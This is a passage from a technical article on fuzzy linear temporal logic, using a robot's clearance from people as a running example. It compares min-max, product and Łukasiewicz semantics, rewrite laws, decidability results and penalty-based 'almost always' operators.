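| 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.578 | 0.5 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 0.645 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.355 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | infinite | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot starts 1.25 m from the nearest person and halves the remaining gap to 1.5 m at each reading. In the last row, it also approaches 1.5 m, but so slowly that the product of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on falls towards 0. The product is 1/100 after 99 readings, even though every reading is better than the one before.

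Few machines that work among people would meet these conditions over unlimited time. If a robot is fully clear except for one reading of 0.9 each year, its shortfalls add up to infinity, so its "always clear" is 0 under both accumulating forms. The Łukasiewicz value reaches 0 after ten years, when the product value is still 0.349. The degree can stay positive only if the lapses stop or shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

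Nested operators lose their intermediate values, leaving only 0 and 1. Take "F G docked", which says that from some point on the robot stays at its dock. If the shortfalls have a finite sum, the part of that sum still to come shrinks towards 0 as the run goes on, so "G docked" rises towards 1 and "F G docked" is exactly 1. If the sum is infinite, "G docked" is 0 at every moment, and so is "F G docked". Similarly, "G F docked", which says that the robot keeps returning, is 1 if the values of "docked" have an infinite sum and 0 otherwise. A robot that sits at its dock forever to degree 0.99 therefore gets 0 for "F G docked", while a robot that never docks to a degree above 0.01 may get 1 for "G F docked". Under min-max semantics the two robots get 0.99 and 0.01, as one would hope.

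### Readings per second

The number of readings in a minute depends on the sensor, and so does a degree that accumulates over readings. For a minute at a steady 0.99:

| | One reading a second | Ten readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.547 | 0.0024 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.4 | 0 |

If the minute went on forever, both product values would tend to 0, and the sampling rate would only affect how quickly. For runs whose unbounded degree is positive, the sampling rate changes the limit itself. Suppose "clear" has degree 1 throughout a robot's run except for three seconds at 0.9. Under product semantics, "G clear" is 0.729 with one reading a second and 0.042 with ten. Even faster sampling pushes the value towards 0, so the product form has no natural meaning for continuous time.

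Slow sampling is also risky, even with min-max. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that a robot can hit an obstacle between two readings even if it is clear of the obstacle at both. Extra readings can lower the min-max degree too, but only if one of them is worse than all the existing readings.

### A claim about constant runs

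Frigeri and colleagues state in Proposition 17 of their 2012 preprint that "always φ" and "eventually φ" have the same degree if and only if the degree of φ is constant from the present moment on. They place no restriction on the semantics.

Half of this is right for every t-norm. If φ has degree a at one moment and a higher degree b at another, then G φ is at most a and F φ is at least b, so the two must differ. (The printed proof has a second "min" where it needs a "max", a minor slip.) The other half holds for min-max, where both operators return the constant, but fails for product. With a constant degree of 0.5, G φ is the limit of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which is 0, while F φ is the limit of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, which is 1. Łukasiewicz semantics gives 0 and 1 after just two readings. The preprint's proof assumes that both operators return the value of a constant run. This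 requires idempotence, which product and Łukasiewicz lack.

The 2014 journal version repeats the statement as Proposition 4.13, with the same proof and no restriction. In the product and Łukasiewicz cases, the correct condition is that φ is constantly 0 or constantly 1. The inequality G φ ≤ F φ still holds. But an engineer who relied on the proposition might think a wide gap between the two degrees indicates erratic behaviour, even though a steady robot can produce the widest possible gap under product semantics.

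### What the remedies cost

The simplest solution is to use min-max. The unbounded degree stays meaningful however long the run lasts, but it reflects only the worst moment. Once a robot has come within 0.6 m of someone, "always clear" is at most 0.1 for the rest of the run and falls further only if the robot comes closer. A single faulty reading has the same effect. After a few months, each robot's score in a fleet may reflect one bad moment and nothing about how the robot usually behaves.

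Hadžić and colleagues describe a t-norm between the two extremes. It divides the scale into blocks, from 0 to 1/2, from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 7/8 and so on. It combines two degrees in the same block using a scaled-down copy of another t-norm, such as the product, and takes the minimum of degrees in different blocks. Lapses accumulate, but only down to the bottom of their block, so a steady 0.99 sinks only to 0.984. However, the block boundaries create new thresholds, so a steady 0.76 ends at 0.75 but a steady 0.74 ends at 0.5.

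Taking the product over a bounded window still accumulates small shortfalls, but the degree no longer falls toward 0 as the run gets longer. With one reading a second, a robot at a steady 0.99 has a product degree of 0.547 over every 60 readings, however long it runs. But the requirement then covers a minute instead of "always", and someone has to justify that length. One repair is to take the product within each window and the minimum over all windows, which gives the degree of the worst minute in the run. This mixes two semantics, but Frigeri and colleagues show that the minimum can be defined within any logic based on a continuous t-norm, as "p and (if p then q)", using that t-norm's implication. They use a maximum in place of the t-conorm in "almost always", because the Łukasiewicz "or" over so many cases would often give 1 regardless of the readings.

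Rescaling by time takes two steps, and only the second keeps the product from falling towards 0. The first weights each reading by the time it covers, raising its degree of truth x to the power of the interval in seconds. A minute at 0.99 then gives 0.99 to the power 60, or 0.547, at any sampling rate. But the result now depends on the unit of time, since counting in minutes would give 0.99, and an endless run at 0.99 still tends to 0. The second step raises the product to the power 1/T, where T is the total time in the same unit. This turns the product into a geometric mean, so a steady 0.99 gives 0.99 however long the run lasts.

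Mehdipour and colleagues take both steps in signal temporal logic, a related logic that grades continuous signals by a signed margin. They scale this margin to lie between −1 and 1. If the margin stays positive throughout an interval, their "always" adds 1 to it, takes the geometric mean over time and subtracts 1. If the margin is zero or negative at any time, they average only its negative part over the whole interval. A negative score still means a violation, but a margin of −0.5 for one second in an hour gives a score of about −0.00014. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), the group's earlier version for separate readings, divides by the number of readings in the interval.

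When "always" is computed by averaging, a perfect reading can raise its degree, so the degree is no longer guaranteed to approach a limit. On an infinite run it may swing back and forth without settling. Mehdipour and colleagues define their score only for bounded intervals. They prove that it is commutative, monotonic and idempotent, but not that it is associative, and means are not associative. Taking geometric means of 1, 1 and 0.25 two at a time gives 0.5 or 0.707, depending on which pair is combined first, so a monitor has to keep count of the readings along with the running result. Some averages also restrict which formulas can be used. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) notes that one of them, which combines the size of the margin with its timing, does not support nested temporal operators. That would exclude "whenever the battery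 runs low, the robot later docks".

For safety, the most serious problem with averaging is that it dilutes a single bad moment. If a robot is fully clear at 59 readings and clear only to degree 0.1 at the sixtieth, the geometric mean is 0.962, which is higher than the 0.95 of a robot that stays at 1.45 m throughout. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* describes generalised means that give some control over this dilution. The paper starts from the Yager t-norms, a family with a parameter p that includes the Łukasiewicz t-norm at p = 1, then removes their cut-off at 0 and rescales the result. A higher p gives more weight to the largest shortfalls. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary mean, and "for all" and "there exists" become the same operation. At p = 2 the robot with the near-collision gets 0.884, while the steady one still gets 0.95. Raising p further brings the result closer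 to the minimum. For any fixed p, however, the near-collision has less and less effect on the score as the run grows longer.

In standard double-precision arithmetic, a product of 0.99s becomes too small to represent after about 74,000 readings, or a little over two hours at ten a second. Adding up ln x instead avoids this underflow, but the total still tends to minus infinity, so the logical collapse remains. The total is also no longer a degree between 0 and 1 that other connectives can take as input. *logLTN* (2023), a paper on training neural networks with fuzzy logic, gives "for all u, P(u), or for all v, Q(v)" as a formula that cannot be handled by mixing ordinary and logarithmic values. The temporal counterpart is "G clear or G docked".

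Operators such as "almost always" and discounting later moments also limit the accumulation, by changing which lapses count. Of the remedies that count every lapse, taking the minimum score over windows of a stated length seems best suited to a monitor that runs for months. It responds to a cluster of small lapses, and later good behaviour cannot raise the score of the worst window. It still needs the time weighting if the fleet's sensors run at different rates.

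## Which laws of ordinary temporal logic still hold?

Engineers rarely evaluate a formula exactly as they wrote it. Many tools first push every "not" inwards until it is directly in front of an atomic proposition, replace unsupported operators with supported ones, and delete parts that look redundant. In ordinary LTL these rewrites are harmless because the old and new formulas are true of the same runs. In fuzzy LTL, two formulas are equivalent only if they have the same degree of truth on every run, which is a stricter condition.

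Even deleting a repeated operator can change the degree. In LTL, "G G clear" and "G clear" are equivalent. If the robot's three readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 are a complete run, min-max semantics gives both formulas 0.8. Under product semantics, "G clear" has degree 0.684 but "G G clear" has 0.494, because the outer G multiplies 0.684, 0.76 and 0.95 and so counts the later readings more than once. Under Łukasiewicz semantics the degrees are 0.65 and 0.35. With a pass mark of 0.5, the robot would fail "G G clear" under either of these last two semantics, but would pass if a tool had simplified the formula to "G clear".

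### What crisp runs guarantee

If every atomic proposition is 0 or 1 in every state, all three semantics agree with LTL. The connectives then follow the ordinary truth tables, so compound statements about a single moment are also 0 or 1, and "next" only shifts values along the run. A bounded G is 1 if all its values are 1 and 0 otherwise, and a bounded F is 1 if any of its values is 1 and 0 otherwise. As the bound grows, each can change at most once, so the unbounded operators are also 0 or 1. A similar argument covers "until". In Frigeri and colleagues' logic, the reduction to LTL also covers operators such as "almost always" when their tolerance is set to zero. Andreoni and colleagues note that the reduction also holds on finite runs.

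Fuzzy LTL reduces to LTL on crisp runs, so any two formulas that are equivalent in fuzzy LTL are also equivalent in LTL. If two formulas aren't equivalent in LTL, they differ on some crisp run, which is also a fuzzy run. An equivalence that holds in LTL can still fail in fuzzy LTL, and tests on crisp data can't detect such a failure.

Min-max semantics loses relatively few laws of ordinary temporal logic. We can choose a threshold c and count an atomic proposition as true when its degree is at least c. The minimum of two degrees is at least c exactly when both are, and the maximum is at least c exactly when at least one is. On a finite run, a formula without negation or implication therefore has degree at least c exactly when it is true in ordinary LTL with these truth values. If two such formulas are equivalent in LTL, they reach the same thresholds, so their degrees are equal. A slightly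 longer argument gives the same result for infinite runs.

Min-max semantics departs from LTL in how it handles negation. "Clear or not clear" is always true in LTL. But when the robot is one metre from a person and clear to degree 0.5, the statement has degree 0.5 under min-max semantics, 0.75 under product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. A tool that simplifies "G (clear or not clear)" to "true" would therefore be right only under Łukasiewicz semantics. If the robot stays at one metre forever, that formula has degree 0 under product semantics.

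Although min-max breaks some laws of LTL, any formula that LTL makes true on every run has a min-max degree of at least 0.5 on every run. The proof starts by pushing negations inwards until they appear only in front of atomic propositions. At every moment, each atomic proposition or its negation has a degree of at least 0.5, so those that reach 0.5 include all the ones that are true on some crisp run. The formula is true on that crisp run, and making more atomic propositions or their negations true cannot make it false, so its degree is at least 0.5.

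### "Always" as "not eventually not"

Whether G φ can be rewritten as "not F not φ" depends on the negation. Suppose "not x" is 1 − x and the operations obey De Morgan's laws, as all three pairs do. If φ has degrees x(0), …, x(t), then "not φ" has degrees 1 − x(0), …, 1 − x(t). Applying De Morgan's law t times gives

1 − [(1 − x(0)) ⊕ … ⊕ (1 − x(t))] = x(0) ⊗ … ⊗ x(t).

"Not F_t not φ" therefore has the same degree as G_t φ. Since 1 − x is continuous, the equality also holds for the unbounded operators, in the limit as t grows. In the robot's case, "F_2 not clear" has product degree 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.316, and subtracting this from 1 gives 0.684, the degree of "G_2 clear".

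Pushing "not" past until is also safe if the tool has the release operator, R, to replace until. The formula "φ R ψ" requires ψ to hold up to and including the moment when φ holds, or throughout the run if φ never does. Andreoni and colleagues prove that "φ R ψ" equals "not (not φ U not ψ)" in all three semantics.

In Gödel–Dummett logic, residual negation breaks the rule that G φ equals "not F not φ". If φ has degree 0.5 at every moment, G φ is the minimum, 0.5. But "not φ" is 0 at every moment, so "F not φ" is 0 and "not F not φ" is 1. The same formula is 1 whenever φ never drops to exactly 0. If a robot spends its whole run 0.51 m from someone, "clear" has degree 0.01 throughout, but "not F not clear" is 1.

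In product logic with residual negation, G φ and "not F not φ" can differ by the maximum amount. If φ has a constant value of 0.5 over unlimited time, G φ is 0 and "not F not φ" is 1. The choice of negation explains an apparent disagreement between two papers. Frigeri and colleagues prove the duality only for the min-max and Łukasiewicz cases, while Andreoni and colleagues also prove it for product, because they define negation as 1 − x in their product semantics.

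Some related rewrites still hold under residual negation. "G not φ" still equals "not F φ", since both are 1 exactly when φ is 0 throughout. "F not φ" equals "not G φ" on finite runs but can differ on infinite ones. For example, if φ has degrees 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, then G φ is 0, so "not G φ" is 1. But φ is never 0, so "F not φ" is 0.

### Competing definitions of until

Let x(i) and y(i) be the degrees of φ and ψ at moment i. Frigeri and colleagues' definition from 2012 looks for the single best moment at which ψ could take over:

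φ U ψ now = the maximum over j of x(0) ⊗ … ⊗ x(j−1) ⊗ y(j).

Andreoni and colleagues' definition from 2026 unfolds one step at a time on a finite run:

φ U ψ now = (ψ now) ⊕ ((φ now) ⊗ (φ U ψ at the next moment)).

A third possibility is to translate LTL's definition word for word, combining the terms for every j with the t-conorm instead of the maximum. For example, we can evaluate "slow U clear" on a run of three moments where the robot is slow to degrees 0.5, 1 and 1 and clear to degrees 0, 0.9 and 0.9.

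| slow U clear | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single moment (2012) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Step by step (2026) | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| T-conorm over all moments | 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.8 |

The word-for-word version gives too high a degree of truth. At the first moment the robot is not clear at all and is slow only to degree 0.5, so a result of 0.698 or 0.8 is hard to defend. The result is this high because the word-for-word version counts the initial 0.5 twice, once for each later moment at which the robot is clear, while the step-by-step version counts it once.

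Under the step-by-step definition, "true until p" equals F p in all three semantics. Setting φ = 1 in the recursion for until gives (p now) ⊕ (the value at the next moment), which is the recursion for F. Under the 2012 definition, "true until p" is the highest degree that p has at any single moment. This equals F p under min-max, but in general not under product or Łukasiewicz. If p is 0.5 for two moments, "true until p" is 0.5, while F p is 0.75 under product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Frigeri and colleagues prove only that an until never exceeds the corresponding "eventually", and they keep F as a separate operator in their product and Łukasiewicz logics.

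That mismatch is inconvenient for a tool but useful for a monitor. The robot that never came close to charging scored 1 for "F_9 docked" under Łukasiewicz semantics, but it scores only 0.1 for "true until docked" under the 2012 definition.

Frigeri and colleagues also state that G φ equals "φ until true" in the min-max and Gödel–Dummett versions. This is a mistake, because "true" holds at the first moment, so "φ until true" has degree 1 on every run, whatever the degree of φ.

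### Weak until, release and the loss of distributivity

Weak until, written φ W ψ, drops until's requirement that ψ eventually happens. LTL can express it in two ways. One is a recursion like the one for until, except that the missing moment after the end of the run counts as 1 instead of 0. The other is the abbreviation "(φ U ψ) or G φ", the form used for the packaging rule in the process-mining catalogue.

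Andreoni and colleagues show that the recursion and the abbreviation can differ on a run of only two moments. Let a have degrees 0.5 and 0.4, and let b have degrees 0.6 and 0.7. Under product semantics, the recursion gives 0.7 ⊕ 0.4 = 0.82 at the second moment, and then 0.6 ⊕ (0.5 × 0.82) = 0.764 at the first. For the abbreviation, "a U b" is 0.6 ⊕ (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.74 and "G a" is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the abbreviation gives 0.74 ⊕ 0.2 = 0.792 at the first moment.

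The results differ because the recursion uses a's degree of truth at the first moment, 0.5, once, while the abbreviation uses it twice. The recursion gives 0.5 ⊗ (0.7 ⊕ 0.4) = 0.41, and the abbreviation gives (0.5 ⊗ 0.7) ⊕ (0.5 ⊗ 0.4) = 0.48. These would be equal if "and" distributed over "or", as it does in ordinary logic.

Release has a similar alternative form in LTL, "ψ W (φ and ψ)". So does strong release, written M, which also requires φ to happen at some point and which LTL can express as "ψ U (φ and ψ)". On the same two-moment run:

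| | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| a W b | 0.6 | 0.764 | 1 |
| (a U b) or G a | 0.6 | 0.792 | 0.8 |
| a R b | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.6 |
| b W (a and b) | 0.6 | 0.629 | 0.5 |
| a M b | 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.2 |
| b U (a and b) | 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.1 |

On this run, rewriting raises the degree of truth under product and lowers it under Łukasiewicz, so an engineer cannot correct for the rewrite by assuming it is always lenient or always strict.

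Distributivity forces the choice of min-max, so choosing a different pair of operations would not help. Suppose x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z) for all degrees. Setting y and z to 1 turns the left side into x and the right side into x ⊕ x, so x ⊕ x = x. Then for any y ≤ x, we have x ≤ x ⊕ y ≤ x ⊕ x = x, so ⊕ is the maximum. De Morgan's law, with negation defined as 1 − x, then makes ⊗ the minimum.

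Andreoni and colleagues therefore need only two basic temporal operators under min-max, next and until. Under product and Łukasiewicz, they add a third, weak until. They then use negation to define release from until and strong release from weak until.

Even a rewrite that preserves the degree of truth may be too long to be practical. In Frigeri and colleagues' product logic, expressing "almost always in the next t steps" using only "and", "if–then" and "next" can require a formula with a length on the order of 3^(2^(t+1)) × t, which is about 129 million for t = 3.

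### Reasoning about every run in advance

To verify a rewrite, a program has to show that the original and rewritten formulas have the same degree on every possible run. Gödel–Dummett logic suits this because its implication has degree 1 exactly when the left side is no truer than the right. So "φ if and only if ψ" is valid, meaning it has degree 1 at every moment of every run, exactly when φ and ψ always have the same degree.

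*Time and Gödel* (Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues, 2022) proved that deciding validity in the temporal version of this logic is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can settle the question using memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the formula, and that the problem is as hard as any that such an algorithm can solve. Deciding validity in ordinary LTL is also PSPACE-complete, so allowing infinitely many degrees of truth does not make the problem harder by this measure. The 2022 proof covered the operators "next", "eventually" and "always", and Aguilera and colleagues extended it in 2023 to "until" and to operators about the past.

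The result is surprising because the logic lacks the finite model property, meaning that some formulas that are not valid have no finite counterexample for a program to find. One such formula is "F (p → X p)". It is valid in LTL, since p cannot change from true to false at every step. With degrees of truth, however, p can fall forever, for example from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Each implication "p → X p" then has the degree of p at the next moment, and the whole formula has degree 1/4, the largest of these. In any counterexample p has to keep falling, which takes infinitely many moments and infinitely many degrees.

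Aguilera and colleagues solve this with quasimodels, finite structures in which a moment may have several possible successors. They prove that every invalid formula fails in some quasimodel, and that choosing suitable paths through the quasimodel produces a genuine infinite counterexample.

The logic also has a sound and complete calculus, meaning axioms and rules from which one can derive every valid formula and no others. In *A Gödel Calculus for Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), Aguilera, Diéguez and colleagues adapt the standard axioms of LTL. One of them is induction: if φ never becomes less true from one moment to the next, then "always φ" is at least as true as φ is now. "Eventually" needs its own induction axiom because negation no longer turns one operator into the other.

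These results do not carry over automatically to min-max semantics with 1 − x, which has a different negation and implication. But the threshold argument leads to the same answers through ordinary LTL. For any threshold c, a program can treat "p reaches c" and "not-p reaches c" as separate crisp statements, add a condition on how they may combine, and run a standard LTL procedure.

### Checking a model of the system

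Model checking finds the lowest degree of a formula over all the runs that a model allows. Min-max semantics keeps this manageable because minimum, maximum and 1 − x produce only degrees that occur in the model, or 1 minus those degrees. If the model has finitely many states and crisp transitions, an engineer can run an ordinary LTL model checker once with each of these degrees as the threshold.

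Some models also grade the transitions between states. *Quantitative Model Checking of Linear-Time Properties Based on Generalized Possibility Measures* (2016) treats the grades as possibilities and calculates how possible it is for the system to reach a fuzzy state, stay in it or keep returning to it. The calculation uses matrix operations or repeats a step until the result stops changing. The same calculation works for a safety property that a finite automaton can recognise, once the model is combined with a fuzzy automaton for that property.

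*Fuzzy Linear Temporal Logic with Quality Constraints* (Yu, Li and Geng, 2024) adds weights and weighted averages to min-max fuzzy LTL. It gives algorithms for validity, satisfiability and model checking, but with graded transitions it considers only runs that end in a repeating loop. In one example, the system has a single run. The proposition *a* is true on it to degrees 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.9 forever, while reachability, the degree to which the system can get that far, falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then 0.3. Multiplying the two degrees at each moment gives "F *a*" a value of 0.35, while a weighted average that counts *a* three times as heavily as reachability gives 0.75. The result of model checking can therefore depend as much on how the engineer combines the two degrees as on the system.

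Operations that keep producing new degrees make the problem harder, though not always impossible. *High-Quality Synthesis Against Stochastic Environments* (2016) uses a logic that allows any functions from degrees to degrees as connectives. Its atomic propositions are crisp and its temporal operators select among existing degrees, so each formula can still take only finitely many degrees. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) gives less credit for later fulfilment, which creates infinitely many degrees, yet model checking remains decidable. With exponential discounting, it is no harder than for LTL. Adding connectives such as the average to the discounted logic makes model checking undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Because of this limit, *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) looks for a run close to the best one instead of testing an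 exact threshold.

For product and Łukasiewicz semantics, the closest results concern modal logics, which describe networks of possible states instead of a single line of moments. Vidal (2019), in *On transitive modal many-valued logics*, shows that for both semantics no algorithm can decide which conclusions follow from which premises when the links between states are transitive, as "later than" is. Vidal (2022), in *Undecidability and Non-Axiomatizability of Modal Many-Valued Logics*, proves that related logics have no workable list of axioms, so they cannot have a complete calculus like the one for Gödel temporal logic. Borgwardt, Cerami and Penaloza study a language for defining concepts and show that its crisp version allows fast reasoning, while its Łukasiewicz version is undecidable. They link such undecidability to the combination of infinitely many degrees of truth with an "and"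 that is not idempotent.

These results suggest that fuzzy LTL might be undecidable too, but they don't prove it. A line of moments is much simpler than a branching network, which may make the problem easier. The undecidability proofs also don't transfer directly, because the modal "necessarily" takes the lowest value over the accessible states, whereas the product and Łukasiewicz "always" accumulates shortfalls.

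There is one positive result for a Łukasiewicz logic with recursion. *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus* (Mio, 2013) gives an algorithm that computes the exact degree of truth of a formula in a finite probabilistic system. The logic includes PCTL, a standard language for probabilistic requirements. A later version, *Łukasiewicz μ-calculus* (2015), calls the complexity of the general algorithms "abysmal" and notes that PCTL has its own polynomial-time method.

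It appears to be an open question whether an algorithm can decide equivalence in fuzzy LTL with the accumulating forms of "always" and "eventually" over runs of any length. Equivalence is decidable for runs of a fixed length, because each formula is then an expression in finitely many real numbers, built from sums, products, minima and maxima. Alfred Tarski's decision procedure for real arithmetic can establish whether two such expressions are always equal. That procedure is slow, so an engineer testing a rewrite would do better to evaluate both formulas on short random runs first, since two moments were enough to separate the two forms of weak until.

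## Can a specification forgive brief or late violations?

Frigeri and colleagues object that fuzzy LTL leaves time crisp. This objection applies whichever t-norm computes "always", because a single moment of degree 0 brings the result to 0. Deadlines are just as abrupt, since a robot that docks one step late gets 0 for "F_t docked", the same as a robot that never docks.

### Paying for each ignored moment

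Their remedy is a penalty function, η. The monitor multiplies a score by η(n) when it ignores n moments or when an event comes n steps late. η(0) is 1, and the value falls with each increase in n until it reaches 0, where it stays. The designer chooses the values. The robot examples below use η(1) = 0.9, η(2) = 0.7, η(3) = 0.4, and 0 from n = 4 onwards.

"Almost always φ" over the present moment and the next t, written AG_t φ, has the following value. For each number j from 0 to t, drop the j lowest degrees of φ, combine the others with the t-norm, and multiply the result by η(j). AG_t φ is the highest of these products. (Read literally, the printed formula drops one moment more than it charges for, but the proof and the worked example that accompany it follow the rule given here.)

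Suppose the robot is clear of people to degree 1 at nine of ten readings and to degree 0 at the other. "G_9 clear" is then 0. Dropping the bad reading leaves nine 1s, which combine to 1, and the penalty reduces this to 0.9. Dropping a second reading would lower the score to 0.7, so "AG_9 clear" is 0.9. The next table compares this run with the earlier runs A and B.

| Ten readings of "clear" | | Min-max | Product | Łukasiewicz |
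|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 1, one of 0 | G_9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | AG_9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run A: nine of 1, one of 0.4 | G_9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| | AG_9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run B: ten of 0.9 | G_9 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0 |
| | AG_9 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.14 |

The operator helps most when the lapses are few and deep. It does little for run B, whose small shortfalls are spread over all ten readings. It also takes no account of how deep an ignored lapse is, so a single reading of 0 lowers the degree of truth no more than a single reading of 0.4.

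Unlike "always", "almost always" can rise as the stretch gets longer. Frigeri and colleagues show this with degrees of 0.1, 0.2, 1 and 0.1 and penalty factors of 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Under min-max semantics, "almost always" is 0.1 over the first two readings (AG_1) and 0.3 over the first three (AG_2), because the monitor can then drop both of the first two. Both the preprint and the journal version give 0.06 for all four readings (AG_3), but this contradicts their own result that "almost always" is never below "always", which is 0.1 here. The correct value is 0.1. Once the stretch is long enough to use every non-zero penalty factor, further readings cannot raise the value.

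The paper's main example is a smart electricity grid that must keep an appliance available "almost always during the day", or AG_1440, with one reading a minute. Ignoring n minutes multiplies the score by e^(−(n/20)²) up to n = 20, and by 0 beyond that. An appliance that is fully available except for four minutes should therefore score at least e^(−0.04), or 0.96. Both versions of the paper give 0.53, which is the factor for sixteen ignored minutes. The factor also drops abruptly after n = 20. If availability is 0 in the bad minutes and 1 otherwise, twenty bad minutes give a score of 0.37 and twenty-one give 0.

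"Almost always" can be computed quickly, even though its definition covers every set of moments that could be dropped. A day sampled once a minute has more than 10^44 possible sets of 20 minutes, but a program doesn't need to check them all. Because a t-norm never falls when its inputs rise, the best j moments to drop are always the j with the lowest degrees of truth. The program can therefore combine all the degrees except the lowest few, then put those back one at a time and note the score at each step. For t moments and a penalty that reaches 0 when n are ignored, Frigeri and colleagues count on the order of n(log t + 1) comparisons, t uses of the t-norm and n multiplications. Their count omits roughly t comparisons needed to set up the search for the lowest values, but even with those included, the work grows only in proportion to t for a fixed penalty function.

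With no time limit, "almost always" allows a fixed number of lapses over the system's whole life. Under the robot's penalty function, the fourth reading of 0 brings "AG clear" to 0 permanently, whether the four came in one minute or over ten years. The operator also doesn't prevent the product and Łukasiewicz forms from collapsing over unlimited time, because a steady 0.99 still has infinitely many shortfalls after the monitor has dropped three. A monitor that runs for months would do better to evaluate AG_t afresh over a moving window.

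### Late, soon and almost long enough

The same penalty function can soften a deadline. Let x(k) be the degree of φ k steps from now.

| Operator | Meaning | Value now |
|---|---|---|
| W_t φ ("within") | φ within about t steps | x(0) ⊕ … ⊕ x(t) ⊕ η(1)·x(t+1) ⊕ η(2)·x(t+2) ⊕ … |
| Soon φ | φ at the next step or shortly after | x(1) ⊕ η(1)·x(2) ⊕ η(2)·x(3) ⊕ … |
| L_t φ ("lasts") | φ for about t steps without a break | the highest of G_t φ, η(1)·G_(t−1) φ, η(2)·G_(t−2) φ, … |

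Suppose the robot has five steps in which to dock, but is docked only at the seventh. "F_5 docked" is 0, while "W_5 docked" is 0.7 because the robot was two steps late. If it instead stays docked from then on, the late moments contribute 0.7 and 0.4, which combine to 0.7 under min-max semantics, 0.82 under product and 1 under Łukasiewicz. Under Łukasiewicz semantics, a robot can therefore cancel the penalty for lateness by staying docked. Min-max measures only the delay, which is normally what matters for a deadline.

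"Lasts" ignores moments only at the end of the stretch. Suppose a robot should stay docked for ten readings. If it leaves two readings early, "L_9 docked" is 0.7. If it is away for the fifth and sixth readings and then returns, "L_9 docked" is 0, but "AG_9 docked" is still 0.7.

With one penalty function throughout, the operators fall into a fixed order:

G_t φ ≤ L_t φ ≤ AG_t φ ≤ F_t φ ≤ W_t φ.

"Lasts" is at least as high as "always" because it includes the case where no moments are ignored. "Almost always" is at least as high as "lasts" because it can drop the worst moments instead of the last ones. "Almost always" cannot exceed "eventually", since it keeps at least one moment and a t-norm never exceeds any of its inputs. "Within" adds moments to "eventually", which can only raise the value. Similarly, "soon" is never below "next".

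A designer can also give each operator in a formula its own penalty function. Frigeri and colleagues consider a web service that must almost always answer within 200 milliseconds until its load reaches 100 requests a second. For this service, it may be reasonable to allow long delays in a single answer but very few unanswered requests. They describe their choice of semantics as arbitrary, with many possible variants, and defend it by citing the order above.

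### FLAGS and the cost of soft monitoring

Requirements engineers had tried softer specifications before. Frigeri and colleagues mention RELAX, a 2009 notation for requirements that are hard to assess because measurements are imprecise, and FLAGS, a language that Baresi, Pasquale and Spoletini introduced in 2010. FLAGS has both crisp and fuzzy temporal operators, so an engineer can choose between "always" and "almost always" for each requirement.

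Pasquale and Spoletini's *Monitoring Fuzzy Temporal Requirements for Service Compositions* applies FLAGS to a live football streaming service. The viewer prefers no interruptions but will accept a few, and after each one the transmission rate should recover within about a minute. The response then depends on the degree of satisfaction. The service can switch to another video provider if interruptions spoil the first half, but a written play-by-play may be better value if they come in the last few minutes.

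The FLAGS version of "almost always" counts a moment as a violation if its degree is below a threshold. It multiplies the degrees of all the other moments and applies a penalty for the number of violations. As a result, lowering a moment's degree can raise the score. If the threshold is 0.5, the penalty factor for one violation is 0.9 and every other degree is 1, a lapse to 0.4 gives a score of 0.9, while a lapse to 0.6 gives 0.6. The operator of Frigeri and colleagues avoids this problem because it ignores a moment only when doing so improves the result.

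Pasquale and Spoletini also measured the computing resources that soft monitoring uses. Their monitor starts a separate thread, a small program running in parallel, for each temporal formula it has to evaluate. Crisp formulas can often share a thread, since one violation makes "always" false for every earlier starting point. Fuzzy formulas mostly cannot, because each starting point accumulates its own score. With simulated data, an "always" nested inside another "always" needed at most 300 threads in its crisp form and more than 2,500 in its fuzzy form. Three nested "eventually" operators, each with a limit of 20 steps, needed 7 threads in crisp form and 8,421 in fuzzy form. The longest delay was still only 379 milliseconds, in an evaluation that should have taken 76 seconds.

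Pasquale and Spoletini conclude that monitoring is feasible because real requirements rarely nest so deeply. The thread counts depend on their implementation as much as on the logic, because a program can compute many of these scores in one pass over a window. The experiments did not involve a real streaming service, so they did not test whether the scores would lead to better decisions.

### Robust LTL: five values and no penalty function

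A penalty function needs numbers that someone has to justify. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, avoid them by grading a violation according to its pattern over time. Atomic propositions stay crisp, and "always p" takes one of five values, here from best to worst:

| Behaviour of p over an infinite run | Value |
|---|---|
| Holds at every moment | 1111 |
| Fails at least once, but only finitely often | 0111 |
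| Holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often | 0011 |
| Holds at least once, but only finitely often | 0001 |
| Never holds | 0000 |

The four digits are the ordinary truth values of G p, F G p, G F p and F p. Each formula implies the next, so every digit after a 1 is also 1.

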